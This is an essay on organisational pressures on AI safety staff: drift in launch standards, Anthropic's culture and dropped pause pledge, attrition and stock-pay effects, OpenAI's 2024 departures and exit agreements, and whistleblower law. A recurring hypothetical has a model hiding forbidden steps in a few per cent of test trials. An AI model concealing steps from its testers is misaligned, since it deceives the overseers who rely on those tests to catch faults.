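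According to Astronomy magazine, most people explained the Challenger disaster as groupthink until Vaughan's book. In Bénabou's model of groupthink, colleagues avoid bad news, while the engineers and managers Vaughan describes study it and sign off on it. Her account also differs from the moral seduction theory of auditors, in which the auditor ends up knowingly hiding a violation. In her account, nobody at NASA needed to hide anything, so a company can't assume that careful reviews and complete records will protect it.

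OpenAI's iterative deployment, which relies on fixing problems after release, resembles NASA's cycle. This approach works well as long as the company can survive each failure and each fix deals with the cause. But a long run of successful fixes can make a serious fault look harmless. Judging each model only against the last one repeats NASA's mistake.

Knowing about the problem may not prevent it. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book appeared, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam broke off and struck its wing, and the investigators reached conclusions similar to those drawn from Challenger.

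### How an AI company passes on its outlook

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he spends a third of his time, maybe 40 per cent, on the company's culture, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Every two weeks he brings a three- or four-page document and talks to the company for an hour about subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. A large fraction of the staff attend or watch. Between talks he answers employees' questions on an internal message channel. He says he avoids corporate language and wants everyone to believe that their colleagues are there for the right reasons.

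All this is ordinary good management, and it gives staff more chance to question their leader than most companies offer. It is also an effective way to spread an outlook, because Amodei has very high status and his audience already shares his mission. In Bénabou's model, attitudes to bad news travel down a hierarchy because a leader's mistakes hurt subordinates much more than their mistakes hurt the leader. By that logic, staff will find bad news easier to face if Amodei faces it, and will explain it away if he does. Frank talks can spread worry as well as calm, and Amodei has been among the most outspoken people warning about AI.

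The most important argument in companies that stress safety is that someone will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, so it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders. On this view, a leading company can study the most advanced systems, show rivals that precautions are affordable, and influence regulation. It must therefore stay at the frontier, among the developers of the most capable models.

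The argument that a careful company should stay ahead of less careful rivals may be right, and many thoughtful people joined these companies because of it. But it counts against every delay and offers no way to identify a launch that should wait. It also requires staff to compare their company with its rivals, which they are badly placed to do because they see their own company's precautions every day and learn about their rivals' mostly from the news. Staff at several companies can each believe that theirs is the most careful, but they can't all be right. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that critics question Anthropic's emphasis on catastrophe while it presents itself as the solution.

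### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company's safeguards should keep pace with its models' abilities. It once included a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless the company could guarantee its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it cited competitive pressure and a lack of regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

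Anthropic has a serious case, because if it paused alone, its rivals would carry on and the public might be no safer. A pledge to pause achieves most when rivals copy it or lawmakers impose it on everyone. If neither happens, a company that keeps its pledge may be ignoring what it has learned.

Critics see the change as a retreat from the safety-first identity on which Amodei and his co-founders built the company. A promise to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one. The founders knew about competition long before 2026, since they had left a rival to start Anthropic. They could have learned since then how fast the race would become and how little governments would do about it.

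There is little evidence of how insiders saw the change. Quiroz-Gutierrez links to a post by Mrinank Sharma, the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, as an example of criticism, but it dates from about 9 February, some two weeks before the new policy took effect, so it can hardly be a reaction to the final text. A company's decision also doesn't show whether its safety staff changed their minds or lost the argument. It would help to know whether supporters of the pledge said at the outset that it should lapse without regulation. If they did, they followed their own reasoning, but capture is more likely if they thought of that condition only when the pledge became a burden.

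### When a changed mind is an informed one

Most of the evidence for capture would also appear if staff were learning from experience. Suppose that in her two years the tester has seen 40 cases of hidden omissions, and her colleagues traced almost all of them to badly worded instructions. Her calm about six more would then come from knowledge. An outsider who had seen only the six might wrongly call her captured.

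Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, accepts this difficulty in his own field and says that the hard part of writing his paper was separating cultural capture from plain ideology. Regulators may have found the argument for free markets convincing, as many eminent economists did, and a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad. He concludes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the result, but he thinks it would be foolish to ignore it.

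Critics of AI companies can also absorb an outlook from their group, which has its own identity, admired figures and friendships. A researcher whose friends all expect disaster may hold on to her fear for the same reasons that an employee holds on to her optimism. A person's calm or alarm therefore does not by itself show how independently they formed their view.

However, people can easily overestimate how much they learn from experience. If each launch carried a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe, a company would still complete 20 launches safely more than a third of the time. A team with that record would feel its confidence was earned, though it had mostly been lucky. The same record would be almost certain if the risk were 1 in 1,000, so 20 safe launches are only weak evidence for the lower risk.

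### Telling learning from capture

Writing down in advance what would make them object is one way for safety staff to tell whether evidence has changed their minds or they have only absorbed the company's outlook. A new tester could record on her first day that she would oppose releasing any model that hid a forbidden step in more than 1 per cent of trials, and give a dated copy to someone outside her team. If a model hides such a step in six of 200 trials two years later, or 3 per cent, and she doesn't object, she should be able to name the findings that changed her mind and say when she learned of them. Someone who has only absorbed the company's outlook will struggle to name any, or will find them only after seeing the result.

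New staff know less, so the limit may have been naive, and crossing it proves nothing by itself. People can also write conditions so vague that they can never be broken. But a written limit at least exposes the drift that Vaughan found, because the tester must compare each model with her original standard rather than with the previous model. Anthropic's pledge was a condition of this kind for a whole company, and Anthropic had to explain its removal in public.

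Another method is to show outsiders the same evidence. Suppose new safety staff put the chance of some serious failure at 20 per cent on average, and two years later the same people put it at 10 per cent. Academics and former employees who also start at 20 per cent then study the company's private test results in confidence and lower their estimate to 18 per cent. The evidence seems to explain 2 of the 10 points, and something else the rest. Hands-on experience may explain part of the gap, because test results can't convey everything an insider knows. The comparison must follow individuals, including those who leave, because a team's average falls when its most worried members resign.

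The comparison works only if the outsiders remain independent of the company. Amodei has championed placing independent evaluators inside Anthropic and other companies, which would give them the access they need. But the regulator's employee who said "I'm one of you" also worked on site, so these evaluators might come to identify with the company too. To help detect this, they could record their estimates on arrival and at intervals afterwards, and another group could review the same evidence from a distance.

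It also matters whether a person's views ever move against the company's interest. Someone who learns from evidence can't know in advance which way it will change her views. If she could predict that next year's results would reassure her, she should already be reassured.

Good and bad surprises need not be equally common. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and runs a check that would find such a flaw half the time. The check will find nothing 95 times in 100, and her estimate should then fall to about 5 per cent. The other 5 times it will find the flaw, and her estimate should rise to 100 per cent. Her average estimate across all 100 cases is still 10 per cent. An honest tester will therefore get many small reassurances and a few large alarms, so a long run of reassurance doesn't show that she is captured. Her response to the rare alarms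 is more revealing. If she lowers her estimate after every clean check but finds a reason to discount each failure, she isn't learning from the checks.

Public warnings are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. After Coxon's resignation, Amodei wrote an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and he promised caution again on the day Anthropic listed. Both statements could cost the company money, which counts against the simplest account of capture. But a slowdown that also binds rivals costs a leading company much less than pausing alone, and the listing-day promise set no limit that outsiders could check. A change of mind that delays a launch is better evidence, because the company bears the cost itself. For a single tester, the evidence would be a record of the launches she changed her mind about and how often that delayed them.

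## Who is hired and who leaves

A safety team can become less worried without any member changing their mind, because its most worried members may resign and their replacements may be less worried from the start.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that the people in an organisation, more than anything else, determine how it behaves. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises his model as a cycle in which an organisation attracts people who resemble those already there, hires the ones who seem to fit, and loses the ones who turn out not to. The workforce becomes more alike with each cycle.

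Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt that its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, several former employees told Nolan. OpenAI lost some of the staff most worried about safety, and Anthropic then hired mostly from the AI safety community. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, according to TechRepublic. That figure covers engineers in general, and some of them may have just wanted to join a fashionable start-up.

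Hiring and departures don't always favour complacency, since a company founded by worried people can attract more of them. But a researcher who thinks nobody should build these AI systems is unlikely to apply to any company that does, so even a very worried workforce will mostly agree that its employer should exist.

Experimental support for the attraction stage is weak. *Do People Make the Place?* describes an experiment in which people received job offers from two organisations and accepted the one they found more attractive. The two groups differed in need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. The experiment did not cover who leaves, which may matter more.

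*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies a similar idea to what groups believe, to explain why a cult often comes back stronger after a shock such as a failed prophecy. The Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, expected Armageddon in 1975, and the group survived when it didn't come. The conventional explanation is that people who have made irrevocable sacrifices for a belief cling to it harder. Yudkowsky adds that the members with the most doubts leave first, and they were the ones restraining everybody else. The average belief in the group then becomes stronger even if no individual's does, much as a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape.

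The essay is an argument by analogy, and an AI company is not a cult. But a company can also go through shocks, such as a disputed launch or the firing of a chief executive, and these may drive out the doubters first.

### The arithmetic of unequal departure

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, and 30 of them are seriously worried about its plans. Each year, 40 per cent of the worried staff leave, as do 10 per cent of the others. Nobody changes their mind, and the company hires nobody.

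| | Worried staff | Other staff | Worried share | Share of all staff who leave in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 70 | 30% | 19% |
| After one year | 18 | 63 | 22% | 17% |
| After two years | 11 | 57 | 16% | 15% |
| After three years | 6 | 51 | 11% | 13% |

Each year the company keeps 60 per cent of its worried staff and 90 per cent of the others, so the ratio of worried to other staff falls by a third. The gap between the two rates has to be large to change the team's makeup much. If the worried staff left at 15 per cent a year instead of 40, they would still make up about 27 per cent of the team after three years.

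New hires can slow or speed up the decline. The next table shows the worried share after three years, starting from the same 100 people and departure rates.

| Hiring | 30% of new hires are worried | 10% of new hires are worried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 11% |
| Enough to replace leavers | 16% | 10% |
| Enough to double the staff every year | 25% | 9% |

If a company replaces leavers with equally varied people, the worried share would fall more slowly but still eventually settle at about 10 per cent, because worried recruits also leave faster. When a company doubles every year, newcomers soon outnumber everyone else, so its staff's outlook depends mainly on whom it hires.

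Anthropic is much closer to the fast-growing case. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates its median employee's tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). It hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI and 1.17 at Google, according to SignalFire's 2025 figures, reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety first.

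The number of worried people matters as well as their share. In the fast-growing company where few recruits are worried, 70 worried people remain among 800, compared with six among 57 in the company that hires nobody. Seventy people can organise an open letter. But a tester needs an ally on her own team, and her chance of having one depends on the worried share. If she has five teammates, each as likely to be worried as anyone else in the company, the chance that at least one is worried is 83 per cent when the share is 30 per cent, and about 45 per cent when it is 11 per cent.

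The worried staff may be wrong. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) notes that prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li consider the AI safety community's fears overhyped. If they are correct, a team may judge better after its most worried members leave. But it would also have fewer people likely to spot its mistake if the fears turned out to be justified.

### How stock pay sorts applicants

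Stock pay can affect who joins a company, because the applicants most optimistic about the company value its stock most. Suppose one company offers $300,000 a year plus $1 million of stock that vests over four years, and another offers $500,000 a year in cash. Over four years, the first offer is worth $2.2 million at today's share price and the second is worth $2 million.

Two applicants receive the same offer from a company. One expects the shares to triple, values the offer at $4.2 million, and accepts. The other expects them to halve, values it at $1.7 million, and takes a cash offer elsewhere. The company has hired the optimist without asking either applicant for her opinion of the shares. Economists have proposed this kind of sorting as one reason companies give stock to ordinary employees, whose own work can barely move the share price.

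A researcher can expect AI companies to become enormously valuable and also expect their products to cause a catastrophe. Still, several safety worries make the stock less attractive. She may expect regulators to restrict the company or an accident to ruin it, or hope that it will pause. She may also dislike profiting from something she thinks is reckless. Stock pay should therefore put off some worried applicants, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

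The effect was probably strongest at Anthropic before it listed. Taking a job there was then one of the few ways for an ordinary person to own its shares, which gave optimists an extra reason to apply. Now they can buy the shares on the Nasdaq and work elsewhere. Applicants who would prefer more cash and less stock probably can't ask for it, because Anthropic's hiring process doesn't include negotiation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Anthropic has advertised base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), so a pessimist could treat the stock as a bonus and still take the job.

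A company can also sort people by paying less than its rivals. In 2025 Meta tried to recruit AI researchers with very large offers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them. He said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which money could not buy, and that some of his staff would not even talk to Meta's chief executive. People who turn down more money elsewhere are presumably less likely to let a share price affect their judgment. But they also believe in the company more than those who left, so refusing to match rival offers can leave a team with fewer sceptics.

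### Anthropic's culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee the company has chosen to conduct it. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Others remembered a milder question about safety choices that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions rather than a fixed script, which may explain the difference. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has held culture interviews since its first day. Two former employees said the stock question was added later, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest that candidates were hearing it by 2025.

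The reported motive is sensible. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Applicants also learn from the question that they may lose money, which could discourage someone who cares only about the listing.

The interview question is a flawed test of sincerity because anyone can guess the answer that the interviewer hopes for. Some candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaching before they apply. As an invented example, suppose half of all candidates would truly accept the loss, and 95 per cent of them say so. If 70 per cent of the other half have learned to give the same answer, only 58 per cent of the people who give it mean it. If the question took everyone by surprise and only 30 per cent of the insincere candidates guessed right, the figure would be 76 per cent. The question is therefore less useful once candidates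 know to expect it.

Screening candidates for their attitude to money may also penalise candour. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told their interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to combine doing good with building a lasting business. The interviewer did not seem to like this. An anonymous post is weak evidence, and the company may have had other doubts about the candidate. But most people would be unhappy to lose a fortune, and someone who admits it has disclosed a conflict of interest. People estimate their own bias badly, so a safety team might do better with that person than with someone who feels sure that money could never affect them.

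The larger problem is that the question is about accepting a decision by leaders who have already chosen safety. An obedient person could honestly answer yes. The tester with six omissions has to oppose leaders who want to launch, and a yes is weak evidence that someone would do that.

Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This is closer to what safety work demands because it concerns past behaviour, which is harder to rehearse convincingly. Interviewers could learn more by asking when the candidate last told a manager something unwelcome, what consequences they faced, and who could confirm the story. The best answer might come from someone a previous employer found difficult, and an interviewer looking for cultural fit could easily reject that person.

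Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise, because AI agents now do much of the implementation. Autonomy here probably means working unsupervised. It may go along with independence of mind, but a person can work well alone and still never challenge her boss. They also report that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. That could help objectors a little, since inexperience is one reason employees give for keeping quiet.

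There seems to be no published evidence on whether people who do well in the culture interview later object more often than others. Anthropic could check by comparing interviewers' notes with records of who raised concerns before launches. For comparison, it would need to hire a few candidates who did poorly in the interview.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

The best-documented loss of worried staff took place at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance there from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. He told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By late August, about 16 of those people remained. Those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together had led the superalignment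 team, which studied how to control AI more capable than all humans combined.

That means nearly half left in about eight months, already more than the 40 per cent a year in the first example. As a rough comparison, SignalFire's two-year retention figure of 67 per cent for OpenAI works out at about 18 per cent of staff leaving each year. OpenAI's AGI safety staff seem to have left at well over twice that rate.

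The count covers only 30 people and comes from Kokotajlo, a former employee who had publicly called the race to build AGI reckless. He said he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

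OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after its leaders resigned in May 2024. Some members moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects, so the closure ended less research than it might appear. OpenAI also set up a committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. But a researcher who moves from a dedicated safety team to a product group may lose a leader who can argue for her and colleagues who share her concerns, even if she keeps her project.

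Kokotajlo thought the departures would affect the people who stayed. He told Goldman that majority opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view at a company. Each time a worried person leaves, the majority shifts a little. OpenAI's board had already changed in the same way, when three members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats after Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023.

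### What low attrition can hide

Anthropic's figures look much healthier. SignalFire's two-year retention figure of 80 per cent means that Anthropic kept about 89 per cent of its early hires each year. One would expect this if staff trust the company's judgment and feel able to object, but also if people who disagreed never applied, left long ago, or are waiting for their shares to vest. Attrition can even fall because critics have left. In the first example, it drops from 19 to 13 per cent a year only because fewer worried people remain to resign.

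An average attrition rate can also hide the departures that matter most. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees leave in a year, including 16 of the 40 who had formally objected to a launch. Overall attrition is a respectable 10 per cent, but attrition among objectors is 40 per cent.

Some employers prefer to track "regrettable attrition", which counts only leavers the company wanted to keep and so excludes anyone it dismissed. In the example, if managers regretted only ten of the 100 departures, the company could truthfully report a rate of 1 per cent. That figure might leave out all 16 objectors, since a manager who found a safety researcher obstructive may not regret her resignation. The measure is useful for planning recruitment, but the company decides who is counted, so it can't show outsiders whether dissenters are leaving.

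Companies have commercial reasons to keep staff in any case. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it depends on key employees, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). A more informative figure would be the share of staff who raised a safety concern and still worked there a year later, compared with the share of other staff who stayed. Small teams would make the comparison noisy, and a company would have to protect people's identities. An outside auditor could calculate it over several years and publish only the comparison.

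### Whether worried staff should stay

When a worried researcher resigns, it becomes harder for the remaining colleagues who share the concern to object, and each resignation does more harm in this respect than the one before. Suppose three people on a team of ten share a concern. If one resigns, the other two still have each other. If a second resigns, the third faces a unanimous team, and Asch's experiments on group pressure suggest that it is much harder to disagree alone than with even one ally. The replacements may not share the concern either.

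People who leave also give up whatever influence they had over small decisions. Kokotajlo thinks he probably made a positive difference while at OpenAI, and in 2024 he still had friends there working on AGI safety. If their managers sometimes listened to them, they would have lost that influence by resigning.

But people who leave can speak more freely in public than those who stay. Leike wrote on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". After Kokotajlo left, he counted for a reporter how many of Leike's colleagues had gone, which is how outsiders learned the number. He and another former employee, William Saunders, also wrote to a California senator that OpenAI's complaints about the senator's AI safety bill did not seem to be in good faith, a letter that a serving employee would have found much harder to send. Former staff can also build outside checks. Steven Adler,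 who once did safety research at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

A move to a more careful rival is harder to assess. It gives the researcher colleagues who share her concerns and strengthens a company that may set an example for others. But it also removes her from the company whose launches worried her. If the most anxious researchers gather at one company, the others will release their models with fewer people inside to object.

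One resignation can have many causes, so a company can easily explain it away, but the loss of 14 people out of 30 is harder to dismiss. Worried staff who are going to leave therefore have a reason to act together. A group could also say what change it wanted, and its members could stay if the company made it. Kokotajlo said the 2024 departures were not coordinated, so the leavers never used the bargaining power that OpenAI's staff had shown a few months earlier, when their joint threat to quit helped bring Altman back.

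Resigning silently seems the worst choice for everyone else, because the team loses an objector and the public learns nothing. Kokotajlo had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 and now says he should have gone then. His regret doesn't show that others should leave, since a researcher whose advice regularly changes decisions has much more reason to stay than one whose managers ignore her. How much a departing researcher can tell the public depends partly on the agreements she has signed.

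## Non-disparagement agreements and the law on speaking out

People who join an AI company normally sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company may ask them to sign a non-disparagement agreement when they leave. A confidentiality agreement stops a former tester from publishing a training method or an unreleased test result, but she can still tell a journalist that she thinks the company is reckless. A non-disparagement agreement stops her from saying that, even if she formed her opinion entirely from public facts.

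Non-disparagement clauses are also common outside AI. The employment lawyer Christine Shen writes in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (2024) that they have been standard in separation agreements for years. Companies usually offer severance pay in return, so an employee who refuses to sign gives up weeks or months of salary that she had not earned. OpenAI's version was unusual because it put at risk shares that staff had already earned.

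### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign its exit agreement. He expected this to cost him nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that the equity was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wrote online that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say, and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms of a contract he had signed on joining.

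On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the agreement banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

OpenAI threatened departing employees' equity in their exit papers. Hasnain's personal website quotes a letter, obtained by Vox, that required anyone with vested units (OpenAI's form of equity) to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, according to a follow-up report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024) adds that the company had threatened to make the equity unsellable. That threat was serious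 on its own because OpenAI decided who could sell.

OpenAI first told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company said this was a change of policy. When Vox asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality" (Vox, 2024). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it and should have.

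Documents that Vox published on 22 May made Altman's explanation harder to accept. Business Insider reported that he had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023, which according to Vox gave the company broad power over staff equity, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. According to Fortune (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, Todor Markov, told a court in April 2025 that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov was not a neutral witness, because by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and he made the statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

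On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the clause from its exit papers and released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee. The people who have one are probably mostly those senior enough to bargain for it, but outsiders can't tell who they are. A spokesperson said that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", NBC Los Angeles reported.

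OpenAI backed down within six days of the first report, after having the provision in place for about five years. There is no public sign that it ever took back anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo seems to have kept his. But a threat this large can work even if it is never carried out. Kokotajlo had already decided to give up the money when he learned he would keep it.

Anonymous whistleblowers then wrote to the commissioners of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. Their letter of 1 July 2024 urged the SEC to investigate the old agreements and check whether OpenAI's corrections complied with its rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports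 that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, told reporters the company's practices appeared to discourage whistleblowers from speaking up and collecting the rewards the law offers them. He raised the same concern in a letter to Altman a month later. The SEC rarely confirms its investigations, and it seems to have announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements since.

### Why a secret clause misleads outsiders

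Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company has a serious safety problem. Suppose also that a former safety researcher who is free to speak will complain 60 per cent of the time if the problem exists and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If one such researcher leaves and says nothing, the outsider should lower her estimate to 31 per cent. If five leave, each deciding independently whether to speak, and all stay silent, her estimate should fall below 2 per cent.

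Now suppose all five signed lifetime non-disparagement agreements, and would have kept quiet whatever they had seen. The outsider can learn nothing from their silence, so her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. If she knows about the agreements, she can allow for them. But if the agreements forbid anyone to mention them, she will conclude without evidence that the company is almost certainly safe.

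Once outsiders hear rumours of such agreements, the silence of people who never signed also becomes weaker evidence. If the outsider believes that half of all leavers have signed, one silent researcher lowers her estimate only to about 42 per cent. A company with nothing to hide would therefore gain from letting its former staff speak freely.

The "canaries" in aysja's title are an answer to this problem. Some internet companies regularly state that they have received no secret government order, so readers can suspect one if the statement disappears. Former employees can likewise announce that they are free to speak, as Cullen O'Keefe, a former OpenAI policy researcher, did in May 2024. If most departing employees did this, the missing announcements would stand out. Some people would still say nothing because they dislike publicity, so a missing announcement is only a hint that someone is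 not free to speak.

### Agreements at Anthropic and other companies

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the summer of 2024 that his company had also included non-disparagement clauses by default in severance agreements, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had come to see their routine use as contrary to its mission, and had been removing them since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI backed down. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

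A critic replying to McCandlish disputed that wording, and was very confident that the agreements had clearly forbidden at least one employee to mention them. McCandlish replied that he was not claiming Anthropic had never offered confidential agreements, only that signers could now talk about them. In the same exchange, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, he said the company would keep honouring mutual agreements.

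Much less money was at stake than at OpenAI. A researcher who refused Anthropic's severance terms lost severance pay, while Kokotajlo expected to lose most of what his family owned. But an outsider trying to interpret a researcher's silence would have been misled in the same way, and Anthropic had little excuse for such terms because it asks the public to rely on its candour about danger.

In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement obligations in ways that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it still offered would have to let people raise such concerns and disclose that the clause existed. This deals with the main faults of the old agreements. But Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, as it did when it dropped its pledge to pause, so a former employee is safer if the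 promise is in her own contract.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to publish the agreements they offer departing staff. In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, to stop promoting a memoir critical of the company because she had signed a non-disparagement clause in 2017. She did not work on AI safety, but her case is relevant to safety researchers considering a similar clause. Press reports in 2025 said that DeepMind's non-compete terms kept some British staff on the payroll but barred them from joining rival companies for up to a year. Staff on those terms still have an employee's duties for months after they stop working.

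Internal reporting policies are also hard to compare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Without seeing a policy, outsiders can't tell whether reports go to a manager who wants the product launched.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They argued that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns. They asked companies to accept four principles:

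1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, and let staff take concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
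4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the principle on non-disparagement less than two weeks before. The principle on publishing confidential information is much harder to accept, because it lets an employee decide for herself that the other routes have failed. She may be wrong about the danger, or publish details that help a rival or someone trying to build a weapon. The signatories tried to limit these risks by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists.

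Joshua Achiam, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the letter could weaken safety teams. He argued that product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought a researcher might denounce the launch afterwards. This is a serious drawback, since researchers can't object to plans they haven't seen. But his argument is much stronger against publishing secrets than against reporting to a regulator. A product team that would exclude a colleague because she might speak to a regulator probably needs oversight.

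Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for describing a culture of recklessness while giving the public little detail about particular dangers. Confidentiality may explain some of the vagueness. It is also possible that they feared future systems and had no hidden accident to reveal, in which case the public learned roughly what the signatories knew.

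### Whistleblower law in late 2026

The letter's signatories asked for voluntary promises because they thought the law did too little. Several laws now apply to AI staff, and the United States Congress is considering another.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 and the Dodd-Frank Act (US) | People who report to the SEC, at listed or private companies | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | SEC fines for the company; reinstatement and double back pay for an employee it punishes |
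| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies and some of their contractors | Fraud, or breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement and back pay |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's rules for developers | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Court orders and legal fees |
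| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, federal authorities or the employer | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, a public authority and, in limited cases, the public | Set by each country; the employer must justify any punishment |
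| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Employees and most other workers | Crime, breaches of legal duties, and danger to health or safety | The employer, a regulator and, in limited cases, others | Compensation with no upper limit |

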